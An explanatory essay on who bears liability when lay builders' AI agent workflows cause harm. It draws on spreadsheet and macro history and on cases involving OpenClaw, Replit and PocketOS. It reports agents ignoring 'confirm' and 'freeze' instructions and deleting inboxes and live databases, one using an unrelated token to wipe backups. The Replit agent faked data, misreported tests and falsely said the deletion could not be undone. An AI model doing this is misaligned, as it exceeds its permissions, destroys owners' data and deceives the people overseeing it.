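# Who answers for the harm when people without engineering training build their own AI agent workflows

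## What a self-built agent workflow is and who stands behind each part

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can read email, delete files and make payments, even when its owner isn't watching.

People with no engineering training now build such agents by picking a model, connecting it to their own accounts and typing what they want in ordinary language. A workflow is the combination of model, tools, permissions and instructions that runs as one automation. The builder is the end user who assembles and runs it, though some bills and reports say "operator". A permission is the access that the builder grants, for example to read mail, delete files or make payments.

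It is often unclear who should bear the loss when a workflow destroys data or pays the wrong person, partly because of how these systems are put together. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes agents as systems whose parts may belong to several people, "none of whom determine their behaviour directly". So it helps to identify a workflow's parts before asking who should pay for the harm it causes.

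### From instruction to action

The developers of OpenClaw, a free and open-source program for running agents, give the everyday example of an agent that monitors a parent's inbox for school emails and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. One run goes roughly like this.

1. A timer, or a message from the builder, starts the run.
2. The agent program puts together a package of text for the model. The package holds the builder's instruction, notes from earlier runs, the new emails and a description of the available tools. Whatever the program leaves out is beyond the model's reach, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*.
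3. The program sends the package to the model, which usually runs on the model provider's servers. The model may begin by writing out a plan. The plan is only more text, and nothing forces the later output to follow it.
4. The model returns either a reply in words or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and the settings for it (in effect, "send this message to this Telegram account").
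5. The agent program runs the tool with the builder's login, adds the result to the package and sends everything back to the model for the next step.
6. The cycle repeats until the model returns a plain reply or a time limit ends the run. The default limit in OpenClaw's *Agent loop* is 48 hours.

Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* sets out much the same cycle for a different toolkit, so the design is not peculiar to OpenClaw.

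The model never acts on the mailbox directly. It produces text, and the agent program turns that text into action. Burgess stresses that however inappropriate the model's output may be, the agent program accepts it and activates the tools. The agent program is therefore the natural place for a confirmation step, where the agent must get a person's approval before acting.

A confirmation step in the program's settings stops a tool call from running until somebody approves it. A request for caution in the instructions only adds a line to the package of text, and the model's output may or may not respect it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting". It began mass-deleting her inbox anyway, and she could not stop it from her phone, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Many builders will not know the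 difference between such an instruction and a confirmation step.

### The parties

Five parties stand behind an ordinary workflow.

| Part of the workflow | Party behind it | What that party decides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Model provider: the company that trains the model and offers it to others | Training, refusals, rules of use |
| The agent program | Agent platform: the product or open-source program in which the builder assembles and runs the workflow | Available tools, default permissions, the place of confirmation steps |
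| Ready-made links to other services | Connector author (a connector may also go by the name of plug-in or "skill") | What the link can do, and the instructions that come with it |
| Accounts, permissions and the instruction | Builder | The goal, the access, and whether anyone checks the work |
| Mailbox, payment account, booking site | Outside service | Which requests to accept, and whether it is possible to undo them |

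One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic both train models and sell agents that run on them. The victim may be the builder, one of the builder's customers, or a stranger who has never heard of the workflow.

Burgess proposes dividing responsibility among these parties by the "Downstream Principle", a rule from Promise Theory, which is a framework for analysing cooperation between independent actors. Under this rule, whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. The model provider did not have to answer the prompt, the agent program did not have to act on the answer, and the outside service did not have to let the request through. Burgess places ultimate responsibility with the agent's owner, and final responsibility for having used the whole chain with the end user. In this account, a user who agrees to the terms and conditions also takes on the risk of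 use, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs.

This is a theory of causes, not a statement of law, and it fits the lay builder badly. Burgess treats the agent program as standing in for the intent of its author or designer, but also holds its owner responsible. These are the same party in a company that writes its own agent, but when a shopkeeper runs a program that strangers wrote, the principle does not settle how to split responsibility between them. The principle also depends on the receiver's freedom to refuse, which is worth little to someone who cannot tell a safe tool call from a dangerous one. Burgess partly acknowledges this, noting that users often agree to terms with little thought, and would allow the blame to shift towards a party that ran its part under a negligent policy.

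### OpenClaw and the hosted alternative

OpenClaw is the platform behind several of the best-documented incidents. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It became popular in late January 2026 and had millions of installations within days, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

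Its centre is the gateway, a server program that runs on the builder's computer or a machine in the cloud. The gateway connects the model and the tools to the messaging apps through which the builder gives orders. The builder chooses the model. OpenClaw itself costs nothing, but the company hosting the model may charge for each piece of text sent in or out. The program keeps its memory in plain text files, one of which holds the rules for the agent's behaviour. As *Agents Unleashed* described the system in early 2026, both the user and the agent could edit these files, so the rules in force might not be the ones the builder wrote.

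An OpenClaw agent's abilities depend largely on its skills. According to OpenClaw's *Creating skills*, a skill is a folder with a file of instructions on how and when to use certain tools. Dozens come with the program, and builders can download others from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* notes that the platform's documentation advises builders to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before using them. In a test the guide cites, researchers at the network company Cisco found a third-party skill sending data out without the user's knowledge. The advice is sound, but builders must be able to read code to follow it. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University describes another difficulty in Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026). People open ordinary apps when they want them, but an OpenClaw agent selects its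 own skills and chains them together, so a small mistake in the permissions can grow into a large one.

Scheduled runs let the agent act with nobody present. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the timer is in the gateway, not the model, and can start a job once, at fixed intervals, on calendar dates or when another program finishes. A builder who uses the standard calendar code to run a job at nine o'clock on the 15th only if that is a Monday gets a job that runs on every 15th and every Monday, five or six times a month instead of at most once. Unattended runs can also begin without the builder scheduling anything, because first setup creates a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes until somebody changes, disables or deletes it, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

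OpenClaw's *Security* describes the program's defaults as conservative, and towards outsiders they mostly are. A regular installation accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. The defaults for the agent's own actions are much looser. An agent with the messaging tool can write to people across different conversations and apps. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, shell commands, the typed instructions that can delete files or install software, run on the builder's machine without asking for approval unless the builder turns prompts on. Commands that run in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the machine, have a stricter default. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator per installation, so a lot depends on that operator's judgement.

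That operator may now be someone who does not know how to work with typed commands, because OpenClaw has become easier to set up. In January 2026 one of the project's maintainers, who goes by Shadow, warned that it was "far too dangerous" for such people. In August the developers released version 2.0, which began as a push for simpler installation. According to OpenClaw's announcement, they cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup, so that people could finish setting up their agent by talking to it.

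It is also hard to say who "the platform" is. TechSpot (2026) reported that version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. An American non-profit foundation now looks after the program, which remains free under an open-source licence. Steinberger has since joined OpenAI but, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation, "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones".

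A hosted no-code platform such as Zapier does similar work on a company's servers. The builder opens an account, picks connectors from a menu, writes the instruction in a box and typically pays a monthly fee. The company keeps the agent program running, stores the keys to the builder's accounts and holds the logs. It can also halt a runaway workflow from its side, whereas Yue had to run to the Mac mini in her home. The builder can see and change less of the software. For a claim after something goes wrong, the plainest difference is that the hosted platform is a business the builder paid under a contract.

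### Accountability, liability and the routes to a claim

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and put it right. Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay for the harm. The two can fall on different people. For example, a platform may publish a candid account of a failure and restore the lost files without owing compensation, while a builder may owe compensation for an action they cannot explain because the platform holds the logs.

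There are five basic routes to liability, and the details vary by country.

A contract binds the people who made it. A builder usually has a contract with the hosted platform and with each outside service, and can claim against any of them that does not deliver what it promised, though the platform's standard terms often limit how much it owes. A customer can rely on their contract with the builder, but someone who has no dealings with the builder typically has no contract with anyone in the chain.

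Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, whether or not the parties have a contract. The claimant must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the loss. For lay builders, much depends on whether they are compared with a careful amateur or a careful engineer, who would take different precautions. Courts in many countries also restrict claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property.

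Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of a defective product that causes harm. It is often strict, meaning the victim does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. Legal systems differ on whether software is a product and whether lost data counts as damage.

In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company that someone else, the principal, authorises to act for them. Deals the agent makes within that authority bind the principal, and deals that only looked authorised to an outsider sometimes do too. An AI agent does not qualify as an agent in this sense because it is neither a person nor a company. A court can still reach a similar result by treating the program as the builder's tool and its messages and payments as the builder's own acts.

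Data protection law covers information about identifiable people. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whoever decides why and how to use the data is the "controller", and a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a "processor". The controller must keep the data secure and tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk, within 72 hours where feasible. The controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance, a legal duty known as "accountability". The regulator can impose fines, and people who suffer damage can claim compensation.

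None of the five leads to the software. A party to a lawsuit needs legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, owe debts and appear in court. People have it from birth and companies have it by statute. An AI agent has neither legal personality nor money to pay a judgment, so for now a claimant has to find a person or a company to sue. Burgess can imagine people gradually moving from treating an AI agent as an artefact to treating it as a minor and, only later, as a responsible individual. But even a minor needs someone else to pay, and giving legal personality to an agent with no money would mainly protect the people behind it.

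### The bicycle shop

An invented case makes these routes easier to compare. A bicycle shop owner with no technical training pays €30 a month for an agent on a hosted platform. The owner connects it to the shop's email, a shared folder and a payment account, and gives it one instruction: "deal with refund requests". The owner does not define a valid request, set an upper limit or tell the agent when to ask.

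The agent makes three mistakes, one with each connection. It wrongly refunds €6,400 through the payment account. It deletes a customer's private photo archive from the shared folder, and recovering the photos costs €900. It also sends the addresses of 1,100 customers to a stranger by email.

The first loss is purely financial and comes out of the shop's own account. The second involves a private person's files. The third has no obvious price and affects 1,100 people who may never have known that the shop used an agent. The refunds and the recovery bill alone come to €7,300, or about twenty years of subscription fees.

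## Spreadsheets and macros: forty years of programs written by non-programmers

Many people in the 1980s were in the same position as the bicycle shop owner. A spreadsheet formula is a small program that determines which cells the computer reads and what it does with them, and most people who write formulas have never studied programming. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) repeats a forecast that over 55 million American workers would be programming with spreadsheets and databases in 2012, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. For four decades, people have disputed whether to blame the software company, the colleague who built the spreadsheet, or nobody when such a program loses somebody money.

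### James A. Cummings v. Lotus

James A. Cummings, a building contractor in Florida, used a Lotus spreadsheet program in the mid-1980s to work out a bid. In the usual account, an employee added a line for overhead costs late in the work, and the line fell outside the range of cells included in the total. The bid left out those costs, and the company had to absorb them.

Cummings sued Lotus. *Software Product Liability* (Levy and Bell, 1990) describes what is evidently this suit, without naming the parties. A contractor alleged that a bug in a spreadsheet program had made it underbid a $3 million contract, and it claimed $245,000 from the manufacturer. Lotus blamed the users' inexperience and said its manual set out the correct procedure, according to Stanford's online summary of a New York Times report of 10 December 1986. By then Cummings had dropped the suit.

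So no court decided whether the program was badly designed or the user had made a mistake. If the usual account is right, the program calculated exactly what the formula specified, which favours Lotus. But a program can detect that a sum stops one cell short of a column of figures, and Microsoft later added a check for this to Excel. Lotus could have made the user's mistake much less likely. Later writers mostly sided with Lotus. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* uses a Florida construction company's loss of almost a quarter of a million dollars to illustrate the danger of self-taught builders paying too little attention to errors.

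Levy and Bell, two lawyers writing about how vendors could reduce their risks, took such suits seriously. They thought a buyer could sue for breach of contract over losses the seller should have foreseen, such as the contractor's. A vendor might also be negligent if it failed to test the program, fix significant bugs, warn users of the program's limits or teach them to use it. Their main reassurance to vendors was that a well-drafted contract could exclude much of this liability. Ten years later, Washington State's highest court ruled on such a contract.

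### M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline

In December 1993, the construction contractor M.A. Mortenson used Bid Analysis to prepare a bid for work on Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. The program, made by Timberline Software, searches for the cheapest combination of subcontractors' offers. According to the Supreme Court of Washington's opinion in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" appeared 19 times on the day of the bid. Mortenson submitted the program's figure anyway. It won the project, then learned that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than it had intended.

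An internal memo dated 26 May 1993, which surfaced after Mortenson sued, shows that Timberline knew of a bug almost seven weeks before Mortenson ordered this version of the program. The writer said the bug caused "two rather obscure problems" when four conditions came together, and did not consider it major. Other customers had apparently run into the same trouble, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer later acknowledged that the four steps in the memo could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

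In court, Timberline relied on its licence, which excluded lost profits and other consequential damages (losses that follow from a fault, as opposed to the price of the faulty goods) and capped any remaining liability at the licence fee. Timberline's president later mentioned a price of $990 a copy, at which the eight copies Mortenson ordered would have cost $7,920, about 0.4% of the loss it claimed. The terms were on every diskette pouch and inside the cover of the manuals. Mortenson's chief estimator in the region said nobody there had seen them because the dealer had opened the packages and installed the program, but the dealer remembered finding the software already open on a desk.

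Mortenson argued that its signed purchase order was the whole contract, so a licence that arrived in the box came too late to change it. It also argued that even if the licence counted, the cap was unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce, because Timberline had not disclosed the defect. Seven of the nine judges rejected both arguments. They found that the purchase order left too much open to be a complete contract because, for instance, it set an hourly rate for support without fixing the number of hours. They held that a contract could form in layers and that Mortenson accepted the licence by using the software, so it was "not necessary for Mortenson to actually read the agreement". They also counted Mortenson's experience against it, since it was a large company that had bought licensed software for years and "not an inexperienced retail consumer".

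The majority's answer on the hidden bug is less convincing. It held that a defect discovered after the sale could not make the clause unconscionable, and it quoted an official comment that treats such clauses as a way to allocate "unknown or undeterminable risks". Mortenson did not know about the risk, but Timberline had a memo about it. Justice Sanders, joined by one colleague, dissented on a different point. He would have treated the licence as a proposal to change an existing contract, and sent the case back for a trial on whether Mortenson had agreed to it. He argued that a vendor that considers a term essential can raise it before shipping the goods.

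The case ended on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, so no court established whether the bug had caused the low bid. Timberline's president, Curtis Peltz, denied that it had in *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*, a report published the following year in the construction trade magazine ENR. He blamed Mortenson's operating system and staff. He said the estimators had carried on after 19 crashes and had not pressed the F-6 key at the end, which would have recalculated everything. "What responsibility does the user have?" he asked. Mortenson's lawyer, Bradley Powell, said the program had sometimes missed the lowest offer or added incorrectly.

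Mortenson had to absorb the cost of the error, though the job grew from a $70 million bid to a $115 million hospital and ended up profitable. Peltz told ENR that Timberline's insurance deductible, the part of a claim it pays itself, was 400% higher than before the lawsuit, and that the company spread the cost over all its products. Without the liability cap, he said, a $990 program might have to cost $30,000. This is the best argument for such caps, because a small firm may be glad to buy cheap software and carry the risk itself. But the argument assumes the firm has some idea of the risk, and in this case Timberline knew more about it than Mortenson did.

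The ruling left a business in Washington State with little hope of contract damages beyond the licence fee, even for a bug the vendor knew about. Mortenson tried to add negligence claims only after it had lost in the trial court, and the Supreme Court did not consider that attempt or decide whether such claims would have fared better. A consumer or a very small business could also argue that the passage about Mortenson's experience does not apply to them, which is relevant to the damages caps in today's platform terms.

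### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Both contractors lost money on a bid, and one of the standard tests in spreadsheet research also involves a bid. The test comes from the work of Ralph Sprague and Raymond Panko, a University of Hawaii professor who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. An adapted version in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) asks for the price of a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick.

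The wall has a volume of 240 cubic feet. Two workers spend three eight-hour days on it at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for benefits, so labour costs $576. Lava rock at $3 a cubic foot costs $720, and brick at $2 costs $480. With 30% added for profit, the correct bids are $1,684.80 for lava rock and $1,372.80 for brick. Someone who forgets the second worker will bid $374.40 too little for either wall, and nothing in the spreadsheet will look wrong.

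To calculate a rate for such mistakes, researchers first have to decide what counts as one error. Panko and Halverson counted an error once, in the cell where it arose, even if it was copied to other cells or made later results wrong, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). Their cell error rate is the percentage of cells that contain an error counted this way. Powell and colleagues, who audited 50 spreadsheets in everyday use at a bank, a college, two consulting companies and elsewhere, grouped connected mistakes into "instances" averaging about ten cells each. They also separated wrong results from poor practice that still gave the right answer. Some researchers divide the number of errors by all cells and others by formula cells only, so their percentages are not always comparable.

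Studies fairly consistently find errors in a small share of the cells in working spreadsheets, but in a far larger share of whole spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) gives cell error rates of 1.1%, 2.2% and 2.5% for real company spreadsheets. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives ranges of 0.38% to 2.5% in the field and 1.1% to 21% in the laboratory. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that 94% of the 88 spreadsheets in 13 studies Panko reviewed in 2005 had at least one error. *Spreadsheet Errors* covers a different set of seven audits, in which only 24% of 367 spreadsheets had known errors, but most of the older audits used methods that were likely to miss the majority of errors. The more recent audits in that set found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets.

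These samples are small, and many of the errors did no harm. "Show stopper" errors appear in only about 5% of spreadsheets, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*.

Even when few formulas are wrong, a large share of spreadsheets can contain errors, because the chances of each formula being right multiply. If a share *p* of formulas is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* formulas are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate and 100 formulas, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The chance of no errors falls to 13% at a 2% error rate and to below 1% at 5%. Even at 1%, 69 formulas are enough to make an error more likely than not.

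The calculation simplifies by assuming that errors in different formulas are independent. *Correctness is not enough* counts only unique formulas, because a formula copied down 100 rows adds only one chance of error. Its estimates of the chance that an example spreadsheet contains at least one error still range from 78% to 97%, excluding one spreadsheet that worked mainly through macros. One misunderstanding can also spoil several formulas at once, so spreadsheets without errors are somewhat more common than calculated, and those with errors have more of them.

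Despite these odds, builders tend to be confident. Panko (2016) argues in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that people remember the errors they fix, and are proud of fixing them, but don't know how many remain. A builder who has just corrected three mistakes therefore feels safer, even though finding them suggests there may be more.

Panko and Sprague found no significant difference in spreadsheet error rates among undergraduates, business students with little or no spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it, according to *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008). Professional programmers make mistakes at a similar rate. In more than 20 field studies, a few percent of the lines of code were still wrong after careful development, according to *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet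 Development* (2008).

Amateurs and engineers may make about the same number of slips while writing, which matters when a court in a negligence case decides whose standard of care to apply. The engineer's advantage comes mostly afterwards, when colleagues inspect the code and somebody tests it. Panko wants spreadsheet builders to adopt that practice and test far more than they do now. A court would therefore learn more by asking whether anyone checked the result before relying on it than by asking whether the builder typed carefully. A shop owner working alone has nobody else to check the work, so the engineer's standard is hard to meet however careful the owner is.

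AI models can now write the formulas too. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* shows a solution to the wall problem from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. The paper's overall verdict is favourable, but it also reprints output in which Claude acknowledged making up a finding that had looked insightful. A made-up finding is harder to catch than a missing worker, since there may be no faulty formula for an auditor to find.

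### JPMorgan and the missing Covid tests

Most spreadsheet errors never reach a court or a newspaper. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 that became public between 1995 and 2026, a collection that leans towards severe cases. Ordinary mistakes with formulas, data entry and data handling account for 71 of them. In Thorne and Collins's view, the errors that led to disasters were rarely unusually large, but people were relying on those spreadsheets for something important.

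JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss is the best-known example. Traders at the bank's London office had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default. A spreadsheet used to model the risk divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the positions look safer than they were. The bank's own inquiry also found that staff had approved the model under pressure and ran it with too few resources, copying and pasting figures by hand. Its developer was a mathematician, so poor numeracy was not the problem. The spreadsheet did not place the trades, and nobody can say how much of the roughly $6.2 billion loss a correct formula would have prevented.

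The bank, and therefore its shareholders, bore that loss. In September 2013 American and British regulators fined it about another $920 million, largely over weak controls and what it had told regulators and investors. The executive in charge of the unit left, and the board halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012. American prosecutors charged two former traders with hiding losses but later dropped the case. Microsoft, which makes Excel, paid nothing, and there seems little reason why it should have on these facts.

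A spreadsheet failure in England's Covid reporting harmed people who had nothing to do with the spreadsheet. In autumn 2020 Public Health England, then responsible for the national case figures, automatically loaded laboratories' results into Excel files. The files used an old format that held only 65,536 rows, and any results beyond that limit were lost. Between 25 September and 2 October the daily figures left out 15,841 positive tests. The patients had received their results, but contact tracers received the cases late, so people who had been near those patients went days without a warning. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later linked the delay to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 deaths.

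The health secretary, Matt Hancock, had to answer for the failure in Parliament. The government closed the agency in 2021, but it had announced that decision before the error. People who fell ill would have had almost no chance of winning a claim, because each would have had to prove that a timely phone call would have kept them from catching the virus.

A leaked spreadsheet is easier to trace to somebody. Thorne and Collins recount that in 2016 Blackpool Teaching Hospitals published spreadsheets that still held thousands of employees' personal data in a hidden store behind a summary table. They stayed online for ten months, and the hospitals received a £185,000 penalty. The regulator could impose it without a contract or a monetary value for each person's privacy. The bicycle shop's email with 1,100 customer addresses may therefore be the most serious of its three mistakes, although a fine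 would not compensate the customers.

### Macros and the warning that people clicked away

A macro is a program stored inside a document. Unlike a formula, which can only calculate, it can open files, change settings and send email. Office workers used macros to automate dull jobs such as monthly reports, often by recording their own keystrokes without writing any code. For years they could pass on a document without thinking about the macro inside it.

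Virus writers exploited macros from the mid-1990s. The Concept virus of 1995 spread through Microsoft Word. When someone opened an infected document, its macro copied itself into Word's template for new documents, and from there into other files the person saved. Melissa, in March 1999, spread much faster by email. Opening the document ran a macro that emailed it to the first 50 people in the victim's Outlook address book, and the message appeared to come from someone they knew. Its author, David L. Smith, admitted to causing more than $80 million in damage. He went to prison for 20 months and was fined $5,000, so in practice the victims paid for the clean-up.

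For the next quarter of a century, Microsoft responded mainly by warning people. Office 97 showed a warning when a document contained macros and let the user choose whether to enable them. Later versions disabled more macros by default, though users could usually still click a button to turn them on. In 2007 Microsoft also gave documents with macros their own file types, such as .xlsm for Excel. Attackers responded by making documents look blurred or locked and adding a note that the reader had to click "Enable Content" to see the text, so a bookkeeper who had opened what looked like an invoice had good reason to click.

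In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet, removing the banner button that let people enable them with a single click. Office would recognize these files by a hidden mark that Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments. People could still remove the mark through the file's properties. Microsoft began rolling out the change in April, paused it in early July after users complained, and resumed it later that month. Attackers shifted towards other kinds of file, including disk images and shortcuts.

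The complaints help to explain the delay. Many businesses depended on macros that a colleague had written years earlier, and a stricter default would break some of them. Microsoft had to weigh certain annoyance among its customers against infections that mostly harmed other people. It was also the only party that could change the default for everybody, since a small office could train its staff but not redesign Word.

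Agent platforms must also choose between warning users and blocking dangerous actions by default. OpenClaw's advice to read other people's skills before using them resembles the old macro warning, and its default for shell commands is looser than a warning. The experience with macros suggests that if an agent asks for approval forty times a day, its owner may soon approve requests as automatically as people clicked "Enable Content". A default that blocks a few dangerous actions outright would probably protect a lay builder better than one that requires approval for everything.

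### How far the comparison with agents holds

A faulty spreadsheet formula returns the same wrong answer whenever it is given the same figures, and an auditor who opens the file a year later can find the cell. An agent may handle the same refund request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Thursday, because the model's output can vary and the full text it receives changes from run to run. A successful test of an agent is therefore weaker evidence that the next run will be correct than it would be for a spreadsheet.

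A spreadsheet with 100 correct formulas stays correct until somebody edits it or feeds it bad data. An agent that makes the right decision 99% of the time (an illustrative figure) has about a 37% chance of handling 100 refund requests without a mistake, and the same chance with the next 100. Its errors may also cluster, because an early mistake can stay in the notes that the model receives later.

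The other big difference is that a spreadsheet's total normally has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. That gives the organisation a chance to catch the error and gives a court a human decision to examine. Mortenson's estimators saw 19 error messages and still had to decide whether to send the bid. In the bicycle shop, the refund goes out before anyone sees the decision.

Some spreadsheets also feed straight into action, which weakens this contrast. In 2003 a cut-and-paste mistake misaligned power-contract bids at the energy company TransAlta, which lost $24 million because the bids were binding. In 2026 a spreadsheet upload error led the City of Austin to overpay 675 employees. Nobody had to read the Covid file for the missing rows to do harm. But some of these errors could be corrected afterwards. Also in 2026, a shifted row in an Excel file sent Sutter County in California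 about $80 million too much in education money, and the county noticed and returned it. Whether a mistake can be reversed may matter more than whether it came from a spreadsheet or an agent. A bank transfer is easier to reverse than the loss of a customer's only copy of a photo archive.

Timberline's defence carries over to agents better than Lotus's. Lotus could argue that its program had followed the user's formula and that the manual explained the correct method. That defence is weaker for an agent platform or a model provider, because a builder who types "deal with refund requests" has not written the steps that the agent then takes. Studies of present-day builders help show how many of those steps they could have foreseen. Timberline's cap on liability works the same way whether the fault lies in a formula, a bug or a model's output, so long as the builder has accepted the terms and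 a court will enforce them. The cap does not prevent a claim from the customer whose photos are gone, because that customer never accepted the platform's terms.

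## Deleted business databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

In the two best-known cases of an AI agent deleting a business's database, the owners eventually got their data back, but neither could count on that at first. Jason Lemkin, who was building an app on the platform Replit in July 2025, received a message from the agent that recovery was impossible. PocketOS, a small firm, spent a Saturday in April 2026 helping its customers rebuild their bookings by hand.

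Only Lemkin, an investor who was making software without being an engineer, was a lay builder. PocketOS is a software company, and its founder knew what access tokens and backups were. But the PocketOS deletion is the better case for working out who could have prevented what, because four parties were involved in it and two of them published detailed accounts.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is a hosted platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Fortune (2025) called him a software engineer, though other accounts describe him as an investor or entrepreneur. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he built the app entirely on Replit, with its agent and its database, and had spent nine days on a front end (the part users see) for a collection of business contacts.

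The agent was already unreliable. NDTV reported Lemkin's complaints that it covered up bugs with fake data and reports and misreported the results of a unit test, a small automatic check of whether the code works. He later said on a podcast that none of the 4,000 people in a database existed, according to Audience Intelligence. On the eighth day, he had the agent write an apology email and found half-truths in that too. He was still fairly positive about the tool that evening, according to Tom's Hardware.

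Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, and he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing should change. The freeze, which Fortune described as a protective measure, was evidently only an instruction, because the agent could still run commands on the live database. On the ninth day Lemkin found the database empty. It had held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

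When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had seen empty query results, "panicked" and run database commands without permission. It also said there was no way to undo the deletion. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already said that a rollback reverses changes to the database, the code and the conversation with the agent.

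Lemkin said on the podcast that the agent "lied on purpose". The agent's replies are poor evidence that it lied deliberately or that it panicked. A model asked "why did you delete my database?" produces text that fits the question, and a remorseful story fits it well. A log of the commands would be better evidence of what happened. The agent's false answer about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a builder who believed it would have given up on data that was still there.

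Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an inquiry into what went wrong. He also announced improvements to the rollback function, as SFist (2025) reported, and said Replit had started over the weekend to separate development databases from production databases automatically. A development database holds test data for an unfinished app, and a production database holds real records. When the two are separate, an agent that wipes the database while writing code destroys only test data.

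Replit could have kept the agent away from live records earlier, and only Replit could have done so for every user. It supplied the agent, the database and the hosting, and its design let an agent that was still writing the app reach live records. Lemkin contributed by keeping real data in an unfinished app after a week of invented results. An engineer would probably have made a separate copy by then. Someone who has never built software may not realise that the agent can reach the live data, and the word "freeze" wrongly suggested that something had been locked.

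Because the data came back, Lemkin lost mostly time and whatever he had paid Replit. The refund dealt with the payment.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud host. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists what followed as incident 1469.

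Jer Crane recounted in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It searched for another way in and found a Railway token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, roughly a disk in the cloud, that held the production database and its backups. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

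The most recent backup that PocketOS founder Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, though the payment company was still billing them.

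More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane complained in a post that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. The post drew over 6.8 million views. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

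The accounts of the delay are hard to reconcile. Crane told Leib that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", but Crane's original post says he alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and got the reply "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Either way, a usable copy existed all weekend, and restoring it would have taken half an hour and spared the rental companies Saturday's disruption. Much of the harm therefore came from a customer support failure that had nothing to do with AI.

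### What the four parties could have prevented

PocketOS could have kept the token out of any file the agent could open and stored a backup with another company. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a careful reader could have known that the standard backups gave no protection in this case. Crane wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. "I thought we were protected," he told Leib afterwards. He also said he would go on using AI every day.

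Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. In Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab listed narrower tokens that work for a single workspace, project or environment, and admitted that the setup screens did not make the right choice obvious. But those tokens limit where a program may act, and Crane needed a limit on what it may do. Crane seems to have the better argument on this point, because if the web domains belonged to the production system, a token confined to production could still have deleted the production database.

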